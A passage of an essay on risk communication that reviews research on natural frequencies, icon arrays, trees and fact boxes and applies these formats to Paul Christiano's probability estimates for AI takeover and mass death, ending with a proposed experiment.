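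The most common mistake was to give the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive, 0.8%, instead of the share of women testing positive who have cancer. A reader of Christiano's list would make the same mistake by answering 11% when asked how likely a takeover is to kill most people. The 11% is the chance that a takeover happens and kills most people. If a takeover happens, the chance that it kills most people is at least 50%.

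Frequencies have also helped doctors and medical students. *Base-rate respect* (Barbey and Sloman, 2007) describes a study in which 48 doctors solved 10% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) reports that frequencies raised medical students' success rate from 7% to 45% on harder problems, including some with several test results.

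Other experiments have had weaker results. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, meta-analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers. According to Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, the full version of 2017 found that on average 4% of people solve such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore raise the success rate sixfold, but about three quarters of people still fail. The benefit was smaller when both versions included a picture.

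Many people fail because they convert the counts back into percentages and then get lost in the formula, as *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) found with 180 participants. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 college students, frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Experiments with paid students at selective universities have had the highest success rates, so the general public would probably do worse than the Salzburg students.

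There is less evidence outside medicine, and it is less consistent. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports a benefit for business problems about tax audits, auctions and quality control. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* reports no benefit. In that study, 14.6% of people answered a question about internet security correctly in one format and 14.5% in the other. People were asked only "what is the likelihood", and some replied with words such as "very likely", so the loose wording may have hidden an effect.

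For AI forecasts, natural frequencies should help most when readers must combine a conditional probability with a base rate. Metaculus forecasts gave AI a 35% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. As natural frequencies, the forecasts could read, "Of 100 possible futures, 18 have a global catastrophe this century, and AI causes about 6 of those." Few readers would then conclude that AI has a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe.

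Rewriting a single percentage as a count would help much less. If a journalist changed Hubinger's "10%" to "10 out of 100", readers would still have no other count to compare it with. The benefit in the experiments came from several counts that all described the same group of people.

### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation. People and animals learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, while percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. Bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants respond to changes in how often things happen. They imagine a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 8 sick people with a symptom and 95 healthy people with it. She can estimate how likely the next patient with the symptom is to be sick from those two numbers alone. If evolution shaped the mind to reason from such tallies, it would be poorly suited to percentages.

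Barbey and Sloman argue instead that counts help because they make it easy to see which groups contain which. Their best evidence comes from experiments by Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez, who described one person's risk in "chances":

- The person has 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection.
- 3 of those 4 chances go with a positive test.
- 12 of the other 96 chances also go with a positive test.

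The chances in this problem fit together in the same way as natural frequencies, although nobody has counted any patients. When the question asked how many of the 100 chances involve a positive test, and how many of those involve the infection, 43% of people answered correctly, compared with 8% when it asked directly for the chance of infection given a positive test. The same change of question raised success from 18% to 58% when the problem used counts of people instead of chances. The difference between using chances and using counts was not statistically reliable.

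Counts don't help when readers can't see one group as part of another. When Girotto and Gonzalez hid that relationship by taking the frequencies from separate samples, nobody solved the problem. In a similar experiment by Laura Macchi, 40% of people succeeded with nested counts, 33% with percentages nested the same way, and 3% with counts that weren't nested.

Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, point out that the evolutionary account expects people to process frequencies automatically, whereas the nested-sets account expects them to analyze how the groups fit together. They found that people's ways of thinking predict their success, which fits the nested-sets account better. The fact that numerate students do better also favors that account. Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?*, showed that some children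 can find exact answers by counting icons, without percentages or even numerals. This fits both accounts, because the icons are countable and visibly grouped.

The dispute matters for AI because there are no past AI takeovers to count. If people need real tallies, a picture of 100 imagined futures might not help them much. But most of these experiments suggest that visible grouping is enough, in which case a forecaster can say "11 chances out of 100" without implying that the number comes from counted cases.

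### Overlap diagrams, trees and nets

An overlap diagram draws each event as a circle and puts one circle inside another when every case of the first is also a case of the second. Sloman, Over and colleagues (2003), in *Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, added such circles to a medical problem stated in percentages. According to Barbey and Sloman, 48% of people who saw the circles solved it, compared with 20% of those who saw only the percentages. The circles worked about as well as natural frequencies, which 51% of people solved in one of the team's experiments and 31% in another. But only 25 people saw the circles, so the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

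Seeing one group inside another should also prevent the conjunction fallacy, in which people read a description of a woman named Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* reports that 22% make the error when asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description belong to each group, compared with 85% in the original experiment. Sloman and colleagues found that this advantage disappears if the two groups are listed far enough apart on the page to hide their relation. Stegmüller and colleagues call the overall evidence mixed because some studies of similar problems found no benefit from asking about frequencies.

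A tree diagram divides a total step by step, so it has to start with one event. If it first splits possible futures by whether a takeover happens, it shows how many takeovers kill most people, but the futures in which most people die end up on two separate branches. Binder, Krauss and Wiesner (2020), in *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events*, designed the frequency net to avoid this. The net has the total in the middle, surrounded by the four groups defined by a single event (takeover, no takeover, most people die, most people live). The four combinations are at the corners, and lines connect each one to the two groups it belongs to. This makes the net more cluttered than a tree.

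These diagrams can contain either percentages or counts, and which works better depends on the diagram. Stegmüller and colleagues tested 335 students in Bavaria on joint probabilities (the chance that two things both happen). Each student worked with two of five formats: plain text, a tree, a double tree (which divides the total both ways), a net and a two-by-two table. Counts helped in the trees, but percentages worked better in the table and the net. In an earlier experiment by Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, counts raised the success rate from 16% to 48% with a double tree but lowered it from 78% to 52% with a table.

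This seems to be because a table of percentages already contains the answer, so people only have to find the right cell. With counts they must also pick the right denominator, and the 2024 study marked an answer wrong unless both numbers were exact. For plain text the evidence is less clear. Counts did slightly better in the raw results, but percentages did better after the researchers adjusted for question order and differences between students.

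Christiano's 11% for a takeover that kills most people is a joint probability, so a small table of percentages suits it well:

| | Most people die | Most people live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover | 9% | 69% | 78% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The table shows that the 22% and the 20% share a cell and should not be added. But it covers only two events, so it leaves out the 15% for other lasting harm, which falls within the 69%.

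### Icon arrays, shared denominators and fact boxes

An icon array is a grid, often of 100 small figures or circles, in which color shows how many cases have each outcome. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* used one to show outcomes for patients with a blocked artery in the neck. Blue icons stood for people who neither died nor had a stroke, orange for those who survived a major stroke, and black for those who died. These outcomes can't overlap, so each icon needs only one color. Christiano's list has to be divided into outcomes that don't overlap before anyone can draw it this way.

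Icon arrays help people keep the denominator in mind. If 5 of 100 treated patients die and 40 of 800 untreated ones do, the treatment has made no difference, but people who compare only the 5 and the 40 will think it works very well. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes research on this error in national samples from the United States and Germany. *Decision making with visualizations* illustrates an experiment by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, which showed that icon arrays can help people who are bad with numbers. Icon arrays may therefore suit a general audience better than natural frequencies in plain text.

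But icon arrays aren't clearly better than bar graphs. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* cites a systematic review that found both formats useful and neither superior, and a clinical study in which icon arrays made people worse at remembering exact figures. Icon arrays may also frighten people. *Too Worried to Judge* found that people understood icons more easily than frequencies, but it also found some evidence that icons have a stronger emotional effect.

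The largest review of such research is the Making Numbers Meaningful project, which drew 1,119 findings about probabilities from 316 papers. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, compared these findings with 35 recommendations for medical leaflets and decision aids. They found strong evidence for using the same denominator throughout and for using graphics that show a part within its whole, such as icon arrays.

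There is also strong evidence against writing risks as "1 in X". *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that "1 in 100" seems more likely to people than "1%", and that the form makes it harder to tell which of two risks is larger. In this form, the LEAP experts' median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 would be about 1 in 333, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, so the smallest risk has the largest number. If the same estimates are written as 3, 20 and 50 in 1,000, the numbers increase with the risk.

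Much of the other evidence is weak. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how well people find, remember, compare and calculate with single probabilities. Few of the findings were similar enough to support a firm conclusion. The reviewers found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better when denominators match, and that they remember an icon array better when it shows human figures instead of blocks. In one large study, people also remembered percentages less well with each additional digit after the decimal point.

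A fact box is a short table that lists the benefits and harms of a treatment. In one experiment in the review, people found specific risks more easily in a fact box than in running text. Of two studies that compared tables with text, one found a benefit and the other found none. In another experiment, people did worse when the fact box came with instructions for reading it. A high-quality study of drug fact boxes found that people located percentages more easily than rates per 1,000, so the results do not favor such rates for every purpose.

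Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose. A forecaster therefore has to decide which misreading matters most.

### Christiano's list as 100 futures

The picture below shows Christiano's estimates from April 2023 as 100 imagined futures, one letter or dot for each:

```
K K K K K K K K K K
K S S S S S S S S S
S S D D D D D D D D
D H H H H H H H H H
H H H H H H · · · ·
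· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
· · · · · · · · · ·
```

- K: AI takes over and most people die (11)
- S: AI takes over and most people survive (11)
- D: most people die without a takeover (9)
- H: some other lasting harm (15)
- Dots: none of these (54)

The picture makes double counting difficult, because each future appears only once. A reader who wants to know the chance of a takeover or mass death can count the K, S and D futures and get 31. The picture also shows that most people survive in 26 of the 46 irreversibly bad futures, which a reader couldn't tell from the total alone.

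The 54 dots are as important as the letters. Ancker, Benda and colleagues report in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that leaving out the unaffected cases changes how large a risk seems. But the dots need their label, "none of these", because without it readers will take them for 54 good futures.

Each icon in an array of futures stands for one possible future, but in medical arrays it stands for a person, so readers may wrongly take the 11 K's to mean that AI kills 11% of people. A small globe would be a better icon than a human figure, which helps people remember medical risks but would make this mistake more likely.

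The same 100 futures can form a tree:

- 100 futures
  - 22 with an AI takeover
    - 11 in which most people die
    - 11 in which most people live
  - 78 without a takeover
    - 9 in which most people die
    - 69 in which most people live
      - 15 with some other lasting harm
      - 54 with none of these

The tree is better for conditional questions. A reader can see that most people die in 11 of the 22 takeover futures and in 9 of the 78 others, and is less likely to confuse "an 11% chance that a takeover kills most people" with "a takeover would have an 11% chance of killing most people". It is harder to see how many of the futures in which most people die involve a takeover, because the reader has to add the 11 and 9 from different branches to get 11 out of 20, or 55%.

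Neither picture shows when any of this would happen, or that Christiano's estimates have different deadlines. A fact box can include this information:

| Event | Condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | None | No deadline | 22% |
| More than half of humanity dies | None | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| An AI takeover kills more than half of humanity | None | Within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
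| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | None | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | None | Not stated | 15% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | Nobody tries to prevent it | Not stated | About 50% |

"None" means that Christiano had already allowed for people's efforts to prevent disaster. The last two rows keep readers from quoting the 50% as his forecast, or the 15% as the risk if nobody does anything. The event column makes it harder to misreport the 46% as a probability of extinction.

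But readers can still add the table's 22% and 20%, and the third row helps only those who already know to subtract the overlap. The table therefore works best beside the 100 futures, with Christiano's name and the date above both, because he has since given different estimates.

### Charts that readers made

Readers drew charts of the list soon after Christiano posted it. One is a flow diagram that divides the possible futures into streams. A forum participant who shared it found it easy to read but noted that the sizes of some streams seemed to be guesses. Another is an interactive model that shows the probability at each point where the future could go one way or the other. The same participant thought this model was messier, but it resembles the tree above and has the same advantage for conditional questions.

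A third reader made a spreadsheet with 100 rows, one for each percentage point. The 46% for an irreversibly bad future fills the first 46 rows of one column, the 22% for takeover fills the first 22 rows of the next, and other columns show the smaller parts. Estimates that share rows overlap, so the spreadsheet shows that takeover is part of the 46% and that some of the mass-death futures are also takeovers.

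Of the three, the spreadsheet is the closest to the lettered picture of 100 futures above, and it has the advantage of showing Christiano's original totals as blocks. The picture shows only the pieces, so a reader has to add K and D to check the 20%. The spreadsheet also keeps most of his wording, including "within 10 years", but it leaves the last 54 rows blank, with no explanation of what they stand for.

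The spreadsheet's maker also had to fill a gap in the list, because Christiano didn't say how the 11% for deaths divides between the 15% for takeovers by systems that humans build and the 7% for later ones. The maker spread the deaths over both kinds in the chart and added a note that the block could move up or down by a row or two. Such a note is necessary because every future has to go somewhere in a drawing, even if the forecaster never decided where it belongs.

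### Whether the benefit carries over to AI

Nearly all of this evidence concerns medical tests, treatments and other risks that many people face. The Making Numbers Meaningful review included only studies about health and excluded those of professional audiences, so it can't show how voters or legislators read an AI forecast.

Repeatable risks also apply to real groups of people whom doctors can count. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a medical article from June 2026, recommends telling patients about "X out of 100 people like you". A drawing of 100 worlds like ours shows no such group, but readers may think that somebody counted those worlds, or that a computer simulated the future 100 times and 11 of the simulations ended in a takeover that killed most people.

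The drawing also looks more exact than the forecast is. Christiano's answers vary from day to day, so the 46 letters could as easily have been 33 or 66. A caption could explain that the picture shows one person's rough judgment on one day. Using the word "chances" instead of "futures" might reduce the problem, since Girotto and Gonzalez found that chances work about as well as counts of people.

An experiment could test all this by giving people the same numbers about two topics. Half of the participants would read Christiano's list. The other half would read about patients after an operation, with infection in place of takeover. Of these patients, 22% get an infection, 20% die, 11% get an infection and die, and another 15% are left with a permanent disability.

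Within each half, participants would see one of four versions, chosen at random: the original list, the tree as 100 futures (or 100 patients), the same tree as 100 chances, or the fact box. They would then answer questions with definite answers. For the AI forecast these would include:

- How likely is it that AI takes over or most people die? (31%)
- If AI takes over, how likely is it that most people die? (50%)
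- What is the chance that none of the listed harms happens? (54%)
- Which of the estimates have a deadline, and what is it?
- Did the forecaster get these numbers from past cases, from a simulation or from personal judgment?

The original list doesn't include the 54%, so readers of that version would have to calculate it. Researchers should also measure how good each participant is with numbers, because a format that helps only the people who are best with numbers would do little to improve public debate.

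The important comparison is between the two subjects. Suppose the tree raises the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points for the operation but only 10 for AI. The researchers would need about 750 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The experiment would be large, but smaller than the 12-country survey on uncertainty and trust.

If the tree helped equally with both subjects, forecasters could rely on the medical research with more confidence. If it helped with the operation but not with AI, borrowing advice from medicine would be a mistake. If readers of the "futures" version understood the overlaps but often believed that the numbers came from a simulation, and readers of the "chances" version did not believe this, forecasters should use "chances".

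Participants could also write a one-sentence headline about what they had read. The researchers would show each headline to someone new and ask what event it described, by when, and under what condition. This would test whether a format that helps people understand an estimate also helps them report it accurately.
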